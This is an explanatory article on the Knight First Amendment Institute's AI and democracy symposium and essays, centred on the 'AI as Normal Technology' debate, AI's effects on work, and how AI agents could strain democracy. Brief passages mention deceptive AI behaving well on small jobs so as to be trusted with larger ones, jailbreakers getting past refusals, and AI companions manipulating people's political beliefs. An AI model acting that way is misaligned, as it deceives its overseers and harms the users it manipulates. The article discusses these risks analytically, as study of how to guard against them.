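# The Knight First Amendment Institute's "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms" Symposium and Essay Series

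## What are the symposium and the essay series, and who made them?

"Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms" is a research project of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Institute ran it with its senior AI adviser, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. The project consisted of a closed workshop in November 2024, a public symposium on April 10 and 11, 2025, and a series of essays that began to appear on the Institute's website that April. The contributors, who include lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, economists and political scientists, write about how advanced AI could damage or strengthen democracies. The best-known essay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence and compare AI with electricity and the internet.

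Columbia and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation founded the Institute in 2016 as an independent nonprofit. They funded it equally under a $60 million initiative, described in Columbia Magazine's *First Amendment Institute Established at Columbia* (2016). The name refers to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press from government interference. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Our Mission*, the staff defend those freedoms through lawsuits, research, policy advocacy and public education. In an AI case, they have urged a federal appeals court to reject the AI company xAI's attempt to block a California law on disclosing training data.

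The 2025 symposium's predecessor was a February 2024 event on generative AI and public discourse, held jointly by the Institute and Columbia's engineering school. In that event's programme, the school announced a continuing partnership with the Institute, and it then co-sponsored the symposium.

### The call for abstracts

In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a call for abstracts, whose organisers wanted above all to study systems that can act without direct human supervision. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and adjusts its plan as it goes. Agents are now usually built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write prose or code.

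The organisers used "democratic freedoms" to mean at least the civil and political liberties that democracies protect and the right to stable, working democratic institutions. An attack that disabled a country's voting system would therefore take away a democratic freedom even if it silenced no one.

The organisers argued that these freedoms rest on preconditions, and that AI could strain each of them. People who use AI assistants to sort through misinformation may come to depend on a few systems. If one failed, or its owner chose to slant it, everyone who relied on it would be affected. Advanced AI could concentrate wealth and computing power in companies that are already hard to govern. It could give attackers an advantage in cybersecurity, although the organisers also cited a more optimistic view. States and corporations could extend their surveillance. AI companions might radicalise people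 individually, and job losses might make extremist ideologies more attractive. The organisers did not assign probabilities to these risks, but they asked contributors how to do so.

The organisers called their approach "sociotechnical AI safety", meaning the study of AI's risks in their social and institutional setting, with remedies that are social and legal as well as technical. On the Knight First Amendment Institute's event page, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms*, they criticised "narrowly technical" safety research for mischaracterising the risks and overlooking ways to reduce them. Technical safety researchers work mostly on the model itself, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or testing its capabilities. But a surveillance system that works as its designers intended can still threaten civil liberties, and repairing the model will not remove that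 threat. The organisers therefore asked for papers on litigation, civil liability, investigative journalism and market design as well as on the design and testing of AI systems.

They suggested four clusters of questions:

- **Aims.** What would a good society with advanced AI look like, which freedoms should people have in it, and how can the wider public help to decide?
- **Threats.** What could AI do to democracy in the near and middle term, and how likely is it?
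- **Interventions.** How can several disciplines together improve the design, evaluation and governance of AI?
- **Methods.** What does this kind of research need in order to take place at all, and what is wrong with existing AI safety research?

Contributors to the threats cluster were free to argue that the worries were overblown because democracies have their own ways of absorbing rapid technological change, or that the real dangers to democracy had much deeper causes than any new technology. The organisers also acknowledged that AI research might plateau. They wanted work that could "look towards the horizon without becoming obsessed with what lies beyond it".

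Lazar and Katy Glenn Bass, the Institute's research director, chose among the abstracts with help from other staff and scholars. Applicants had until September 20, 2024 to submit abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words. The organisers planned for 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words each, with an honorarium of $6,000 per paper for co-authors to share. Drafts were due on October 25, less than a month after the organisers expected to notify the chosen authors, and the closed workshop followed on November 18 and 19. Authors then had the winter to revise, ideally with time for peer review before the public event. They could publish the same work later in a journal or elsewhere.

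### The symposium

The public event took place at Columbia's Lee C. Bollinger Forum and online. It had seven panels and two keynote addresses, according to the programme that Sobieski (2025) reproduced in a message to a civic technology group at the World Wide Web Consortium.

The first panel was about regulation. In the organisers' view, liberal democracies had almost agreed on how to regulate narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) when ChatGPT arrived and general-purpose systems came to dominate the debate. Panelists were to discuss how the proposals should change, and whether regulation could work at all while the geopolitical order was shifting. The second panel was about the political and economic effects of AI agents, on the view that language models will matter most for the agents they make possible and less for the text they produce. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University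 then gave the first keynote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Video* page has recordings of his keynote and the first five panels.

Panel three covered how to evaluate and design safe AI. Panel four considered whether AI could help people reach agreement in democratic deliberation. Panel five, which opened the second day, considered whether general-purpose AI could improve a digital public sphere that, by most accounts, narrow AI had made worse.

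Some speakers doubted that agreement was the right goal. Reisman (2025) reported several of their remarks in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*. Kevin Feng, who co-wrote one of the essays, said that AI is most useful to people who have a concrete idea of what they want, whereas democracy has to work without concrete answers or complete information. Spencer Overton of George Washington University accepted that AI may help bridge different points of view, but saw moral and practical reasons to preserve some disagreement. Lazar was more hopeful about AI agents, provided they complement democratic deliberation rather than replace it. Sydney Levine of the Allen Institute for AI said that communities and institutions help establish norms, but people have to interpret them in their own context.

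#### Free expression and democratic backsliding

The sixth panel was the closest to the Institute's usual work. It covered two free speech problems, one caused by companies and the other by governments. Companies use alignment techniques, which are methods of training a model to behave as they wish, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment. A model trained this way may refuse to help with lawful expression, and the organisers counted "jailbreakers", users who try to get around such refusals, among the people whose expressive interests are at stake. The organisers also wrote that, at a time of rising authoritarianism, researchers on AI risk were facing unprecedented political intervention in the content and methods of their work.

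It is hard to solve both problems with the same tool. A law that forced companies to loosen their refusals would reduce private control over users' expression, but it would also give the state some control over what models write. Leaving companies alone avoids that danger but keeps users under private control. The panel was asked to find a way to protect expression from both kinds of control while keeping AI safe. The Institute had already published a partial answer for researchers, a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for legal and technical "safe harbors" that would protect people who test AI systems for flaws.

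The panel also discussed subjects other than AI models, including lawfare (the use of legal proceedings to wear down opponents) and the worldwide decline of democracy. The next speaker, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth of Harvard University, referred back to both.

#### Chenoweth's keynote

Chenoweth (2025) began *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* by saying, "I know very little about AI." Chenoweth studies how mass movements succeed and fail, and most of the talk was about that. Over the past 125 years, movements that sought to overthrow a regime or win independence mainly by non-violent means succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. That advantage has been shrinking. Success rates for both kinds have fallen, and those of non-violent movements have fallen especially fast in the last ten years, even though people now use protests, strikes and boycotts more than ever.

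Armed and unarmed movements are both failing more often, so Chenoweth looked for a common cause and concluded that governments have learned from one another. Successful movements draw in people from every part of society, win over the police, officials and business leaders on whom a ruler depends, make repression backfire, and vary their tactics. Governments have developed a counter to each of these strengths. They buy off or purge potential defectors, dominate the flow of information, jail selected individuals instead of attacking crowds, and set groups against one another. Chenoweth thought AI mainly served the last three purposes, for example through surveillance and propaganda. Another possible explanation for part of the decline in success, which the talk did not address, is that if more movements start, more of them may start with too little support to win.

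Chenoweth proposed that movements use AI too. It could map a ruler's supporters, draft messages, translate, help with legal documents, flag signs of infiltration or surveillance, and let organisers test a plan without the risk of trying it in the street. The most concrete example came from Russia in 2018, where a group wrote an algorithm to search polling-station video for unusual movements at the ballot box. It found hundreds of cases of people stuffing in pre-marked ballots. But that was image analysis from before the current generation of language models, and most of the other uses were suggestions. Chenoweth called for a way to assess whether AI tools actually help or hinder movements.

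The talk included objections to its own ideas. Activists who type their plans into a commercial system may be giving them to the people they oppose, so movements would need independent platforms, which take a lot of computing power. An AI coach would have to learn from historical campaigns, and Chenoweth was not sure that what worked 60 years ago would work now. Software could not replace the slow, messy deliberation that makes movements creative, though it might give organisers more time for it.

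#### Transformative AI

The last panel looked furthest ahead. In its description, the organisers were confident that AI would have massive effects on society even if its capabilities stalled at the level of April 2025. They said that far more transformative systems could arrive within the decade if progress continued at roughly the same pace. The panelists were to say what "transformative" means, how such AI would differ from existing systems, and how societies could become resilient enough to absorb the shocks and recover from them.

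Reisman recalled that this panel discussed the drive towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and new questions about systems in which many AI agents interact. Definitions of AGI vary. In his essay for the series, the economist Daniel Susskind uses the term to mean machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people.

Critics may object that looking ahead in this way feeds hype, distracts from present harms and relies on predictions that will turn out false. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar replies that it should consider only the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. This scope is narrower than the panel's title suggests, since it may exclude a system unlike anything built so far.

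#### Reception

Richard Reisman, a technology writer and fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, attended the symposium and published an assessment of it in *Tech Policy Press* that July. He found many viewpoints but no single principle around which the field could organise, and thought it might be too much to expect one from such a mixed group. He proposed organising around the question of whom an AI system serves. At the event he had repeatedly argued for personal AI agents that are loyal to their users, and he reported that several speakers were generally supportive. Because his article partly argues for that idea, it is better evidence of what individual speakers said than of the meeting's overall direction.

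### The essays

The Knight First Amendment Institute's project page has twelve essay entries, the low end of the 12 to 16 papers that the organisers had planned. Eleven essays on the Institute's website fit the project's themes closely:

- Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 15, 2025), on an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence.
- Daniel Susskind, *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, on the future of work as AI becomes more productive.
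- Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang and colleagues, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, on testing for harms that develop over repeated use.
- Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, on a scale for how independently an agent operates.
- MH Tessler, Georgina Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, on language models as mediators between people who disagree.
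- Farrell and Han (2025), *AI and Democratic Publics* (August 2025), on the assumptions about politics behind proposals to improve democracy with AI.
- Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, on how agents might affect democratic values.
- Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert and colleagues, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, on measuring who has the power to shape AI.
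- Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, on where and how to intervene against AI's risks.
- Lazar, *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, on how to think about AI that does not exist yet.
- Manon Revel, Smitha Milli and colleagues, *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, on ordering online comments so that diverse viewpoints appear.

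The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page appears to list items from newest to oldest. If so, the essays by Susskind, Ibrahim, Feng and Tessler came out between spring and August 2025, and those by Lazar and Cuéllar, Kim, and Mulligan came out between August 2025 and May 2026.

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, may be the twelfth essay. Farrell and Shalizi deny that AGI could free bureaucracy from its human character. Including the essay would match the project page's count of twelve, and Farrell took part in the project from the start. But it appeared on May 11, 2026, thirteen months after the symposium, and the Institute's AI page does not assign it to any series.

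The series came only partly from an open competition. The call for abstracts named twelve confirmed participants, nine of whom later wrote for the series. Only the essays that Feng, Ibrahim and Revel each wrote with co-authors have no author from that list. Alongside outside critics of AI, the list included Tessler, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the systems under discussion.

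## Will AI change society as slowly as earlier technologies did?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades. They call it a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will shape its effects as much as the technology does. They present this as the median outcome, without assigning probabilities, and exclude military AI from their analysis.

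### Invention, application and diffusion

Forecasts of sudden change often fail to distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes people and organisations make to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each process has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not cause sudden economic change.

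Product development is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took over two decades, because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of driving. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra restates the point that developers must wait for failures to learn from, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. Organisations also leave much of their know-how unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one.

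Diffusion can take even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

Caution slows adoption further where decisions have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The health-records company Epic tried a more complex model to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the model look accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

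They also doubt that performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, reveals much about usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but that exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a court filing takes judgment, and there is no single correct answer to mark it against. They think the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least typical of professional work. They would rather give professionals a finished product and measure how much it helps in realistic conditions.

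Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods were arbitrarily fast.

### Work, control and risk

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, generally assume that such a system would gain power over the world, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from gaining that power. They would borrow methods from other kinds of engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. These methods don't require a person to approve every action, because Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval would soon become rubber-stamping.

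They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers now supervise machines that replaced manual labour. They expect companies to want people to do this work, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

They apply the same reasoning to four risks. They think developers and the businesses using AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They see arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as an old problem that regulators have solved in industries from steamboats to meatpacking by making companies bear the costs of their carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But they acknowledge that social media has not followed this pattern,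 partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a request to a model often doesn't reveal how the output will be used. A marketer and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. The essay therefore recommends relying mainly on email filters, secure browsers and other defences at the point of attack to prevent misuse. To guard against biological weapons, it recommends screening purchases of dangerous materials and equipment.

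Of the risks they consider, Narayanan and Kapoor take catastrophic misalignment least seriously. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call the catastrophic risk "speculative" because further research might show that it is zero, as further observations can show that an asteroid will miss the Earth. They argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. This is a good answer to the worry about literal-minded machines, but a weaker one for deceptive machines, which could behave well in minor jobs in order to be given major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of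 power, which can arise without any malfunction.

### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first, preparing society to recover from shocks rather than trying to prevent every one. Lazar and Cuéllar also call for resilient institutions in their essay for the series. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures would help however AI develops: protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report serious incidents, and shielding whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download, would spread defensive tools but make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these measures too, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

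The alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would fail because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also make many products depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 that a measure is extraordinary if it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the more justification it needs. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched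 uranium that nuclear controls relied on.

They also say that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Safety therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from each new capability than attackers do, and on whether governments pay for resilience, which they admit governments have been reluctant to do.

### The reception and the main objections

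The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems accelerate AI research until they become superintelligent. Commentators soon treated the two as rivals. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect, called the essay important though "much less hyped". A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, thought its title could become the slogan of a school of thought, as "Code is Law" had. The technology publisher O'Reilly ran an enthusiastic article. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor counted three New York Times opinion pieces in a single month that discussed the essay in depth.

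Scott Alexander and colleagues, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the speed of adoption. While hospitals deliberated about sepsis software, doctors began consulting ChatGPT. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

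Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the two sides are counting different things. Counting hours of use also leaves out part of the critics' point, since an official might use a chatbot to decide an important policy in a single session.

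The two sides disagree more deeply about AI that improves AI. Alexander's group expects a self-reinforcing loop to begin within two to ten years inside AI laboratories, which face little regulation and adopt their own tools immediately. They reject the idea that slow learning from experience sets a lasting limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, they argue, so a machine that learned as efficiently from its data would not need two decades to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research, but the group replied that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep.

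In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design, because it still needs experiments, customers and legal permission. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, raises the same issue in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

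Critics also dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the humans no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because it rewards rapid calculation. Oliviahelens offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, since speed was not the obstacle there and AI still became far more accurate than people.

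Oliviahelens also argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it, since earlier technologies helped people think and AI may do the thinking itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in the guide that they were only proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They admitted that many readers would find this claim almost tautological. That makes the general thesis hard to refute, so their more specific predictions matter more.

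### The thesis in late 2026

AI capabilities have advanced very quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and the public were furthest off. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they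 reached 94% by September.

Use within organisations has grown more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of US employees said they used AI at work daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

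Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gap between what AI can do and what organisations gain from it. The rapid progress on benchmarks does not contradict them, because they warned in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. But less than two years of data cannot confirm a prediction about decades. One would also expect flat profits early in a fast transformation, if companies had only begun to reorganise.

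Other evidence counts against them. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July, so customers are paying for AI much sooner than expected, even if it has yet to raise their profits. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that programmers still had to build each product by hand, even as AI methods became more general. But Oliviahelens points out that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected results on easily scored tasks to be misleading, but METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

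Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest prediction is that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that the best people are already close to that limit. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander found the best people and the best AI systems too close to separate. Humans took the first two places in a recent tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's AI also beat every human in a finance tournament. The prediction therefore still held in mid-2026, but barely. If AI keeps improving at the rate Alexander reports, it should be well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027. If it levels off near them, Narayanan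 and Kapoor will have been right about something few of their critics expected.

They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Oliviahelens thinks this prediction is already becoming false and cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued humans in debates. But people lose little by changing their opinion in a debate. Oliviahelens also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are much closer to the harm the prediction is about. These cases show that a conversation with AI can precede a terrible act, but not how AI compares with a skilled human manipulator, so the prediction remains largely untested.

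Narayanan and Kapoor's later work deals more with measurement. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and several co-authors proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. In May 2026 they and their colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. The researchers still accepted that agents can now work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help, and they called for independent tests on long, realistic projects.

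In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed in the original essay, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

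### If machines can do everything

Daniel Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do?* instead supposes that AGI has arrived and that machines outdo people at every economically useful task. Farrell and Shalizi complain that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone, but Susskind uses it as a limiting case in an economic argument. Economists once thought machines could not do tasks that depend on judgment, such as medical diagnosis, until they managed diagnosis by working differently from doctors. Susskind therefore assumes that no task is beyond machines, and gives three reasons why some work might remain for people anyway.

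#### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of something else to do it than another worker would. In a hypothetical example, a machine can produce 100 reports or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal, while the person gives up only half a report.

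Suppose that customers want two meals and as many reports as possible, and that the machine and the person each work for an hour:

| Who does what | Meals | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| The person writes; the machine cooks for 6 minutes and writes for 54 | 2 | 1 + 90 = 91 |
| The person cooks; the machine writes for the whole hour | 2 | 100 |

The person should cook, because this frees the machine to write more reports. Suppose, though, that machine time costs $50 an hour. No employer would pay the person more than $5 an hour to cook, since the machine could make the same two meals in six minutes, for $5. If machine time became ten times cheaper, that ceiling would fall to 50 cents. The person would still have the comparative advantage in cooking, because each meal the machine cooked would still mean five fewer reports. Whether the person could live on the wage would depend on rent and other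 prices, which comparative advantage doesn't determine.

Susskind makes this reservation himself. In some of his own economic models, wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Other economists have found better outcomes, but one of the best-known results depends heavily on whether the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people. Susskind concludes that no economic law guarantees enough well-paid work for everyone.

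#### Preference and moral judgment

People may also want a human to do something even when a machine would do it better. Chess has become more popular since computers surpassed the best players, because spectators enjoy watching people push their limits. Someone who is dying may want a companion who feels their suffering as well as recognising it. But Susskind thinks professionals often overestimate this preference. Many customers who once dealt with a friendly cashier or accountant turned out to want only their shopping or a completed tax return. Tastes can also change. Patients may stop preferring human doctors if machines become good enough, and audiences may come to admire music because an AI system composed it.

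The third limit is moral. Some people believe that a human ought to sentence a criminal or decide whether to fire a weapon, because only a human can exercise real moral judgment or bear responsibility. Susskind thinks this limit could hold if people hold that belief regardless of how well machines perform, though he expects AGI to test even their conviction. If performance matters to them at all, a good enough machine would eventually overcome their objection.

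The same doubt applies to the jobs in AI control that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee. They expect companies to employ people to supervise AI mainly because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. If machines became better supervisors than people, that commercial reason would disappear, and the jobs would depend on law or on a moral conviction that humans should remain in charge.

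## How could AI agents weaken or strengthen democracy?

Susskind imagines machines that outperform people at every useful task. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (September 2025), Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar consider a nearer possibility, in which agents match competent or expert people at a wide range of computer work but still need people to start or oversee them. They distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to finish a given task without supervision, from role-autonomy, the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing the tasks. An agent that researches a housing report on request has task-autonomy. A policy analyst who notices that the city needs such a report and writes it unprompted also has role-autonomy. The essay is about agents with plenty of task-autonomy and little role-autonomy.

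A language model alone can only respond to a prompt. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it take in information, act (for example by running code or using a website), remember earlier steps and check its work. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that agents may remain too unreliable for important jobs for years, as self-driving cars did.

### Anticipatory ethics

Lazar and Cuéllar use anticipatory ethics, which means identifying the likely harms and benefits of a technology's features before people use it widely, without forecasting its net effect. A forecaster might estimate the chance that a particular democracy will fail by 2035, and a scenario might tell one plausible story about the next few years, as *AI 2027* does. Lazar and Cuéllar ask narrower questions, such as whether an agent's ability to keep up a friendship makes political manipulation easier. A legislator can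 act on the answer without knowing whether agents will do more good than harm overall. But the method cannot show which danger is greatest, or whether agents should arrive faster or slower. Lazar and Cuéllar don't claim that it is better than other methods, and they acknowledge that some readers may see its modesty as a flaw.

People who use this method often exaggerate a technology's importance because they look at little else. When generative AI was new, many predicted that fake images and text would bring down democracies. Lazar and Cuéllar think such content has hardly mattered so far, because democracies face so many other threats. They therefore begin with those threats and ask what agents would add. They also look beyond elections, where each side soon copies the other's tools, and consider whether people can still take part in decisions, delegate them, and exercise their civil liberties.

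### Strains that agents could worsen

Economic inequality is one of these strains, and agents could add to it by doing much white-collar work faster and more cheaply than people. Voters tend to avoid political risks while their lives are improving, but they have less reason to protect the existing order once they have lost good jobs. Lazar and Cuéllar point to the American factory towns that lost work to China, where employment took more than a decade to recover and resentment helped politicians with authoritarian leanings. Better gadgets and services would not make up for such losses. Supporters of Europe's far-right parties have had two decades of these improvements and still back those parties.

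The profits from AI agents might go to very few companies. American employers pay over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had revenues of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. Lazar and Cuéllar think agents could easily double or triple those revenues. To double them, the companies would have to collect about a sixth of the wage bill, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's expectation that agents will be very cheap. If agents cost a tenth of a human wage, replacing every worker in the country would bring in only $1.25 trillion a year. Inequality could still grow, but most of the savings would go to the customers who use agents rather than the companies that sell them.

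Technology companies could also gain power over what people do. A social media company now sets rules mainly for its own site. If people shop, read and write through a company's agent, the company will influence everything they do online. By 2025 the leading AI companies had released, or were developing, agents that could operate a web browser for their users. Lazar and Cuéllar think the danger would be much smaller if people could easily switch between competing agents, but they doubt that such a market would last without deliberate support.

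The essay is more cautious about public debate. Evidence that social media algorithms control people's opinions or seal them in "filter bubbles" is weak. Mistrust is the clearer harm, and agents could add to it. People can often expose a simple bot with a trick prompt, but an agent could defend a false claim with arguments and sources. If people can't tell whether they are arguing with a person, many may give up and leave.

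The last strain is autocratic legalism, in which elected leaders use legal tools to make courts, the media and universities dependent on them. States already collect more surveillance data than officials can review. An agent could combine video, audio and messages to identify a critic, then begin proceedings against them. Lazar and Cuéllar compare such a system to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

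### Manipulation by AI companions

Advertisers and campaigners have mostly tried to persuade people by talking at them, with modest results. A relationship is more effective, because people give weight to the opinions of those they trust and want to please. A human manipulator needs a long time to win someone's trust and may fail, but an AI companion could do it at almost no cost.

Lazar and Cuéllar describe three ways a manipulator could use an AI agent to exploit friendship. The manipulator could start a friendship, let an agent maintain it, and step in at decisive moments. The agent could pose as a person and run the whole relationship. Or someone could befriend a companion they know is an AI, and the manipulator could later gain control of its provider.

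Lazar and Cuéllar admitted in 2025 that nobody knew how well a political group could use people's attachment to AI companions to change their beliefs, and that testing this could be unethical. The debate experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people supports part of their case, but the debaters had just met, so there was no relationship to exploit. There is better evidence that people can form such attachments. Lazar and Cuéllar cite research in which people became strongly attached to their companions, and older studies in which people confided too much in very simple chatbots. But attachment alone does not show that a political group could exploit it.

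*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary safety tests would miss this kind of harm. Most tests score a model's answer to a single prompt. A student might become dependent on an AI companion after months of daily conversation, even though each reply would pass the test. The usual tests also assume all users are alike and measure the text rather than its effect on the reader.

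They propose starting with what a user wants from the system and how they use it. Researchers would then trace a path from the model's behaviour to a change in the person, such as a new belief, a different decision or greater dependence. They could get the data in several ways:

- **Chat logs** show real behaviour on a huge scale, but companies keep most of them private, and it is hard to establish causes from them.
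- **Controlled studies** can establish causes, but they are expensive and artificial, and may expose participants to the harm under study.
- **Simulated users** avoid that risk, but may misrepresent people, especially those from marginalised groups.

Once an experiment has linked a pattern of replies to an effect on people, developers can check for that pattern with a quick automated test. Testing would have to continue for as long as people use the companion, because a test before release would miss Lazar and Cuéllar's third case, in which the companion later gets a new owner.

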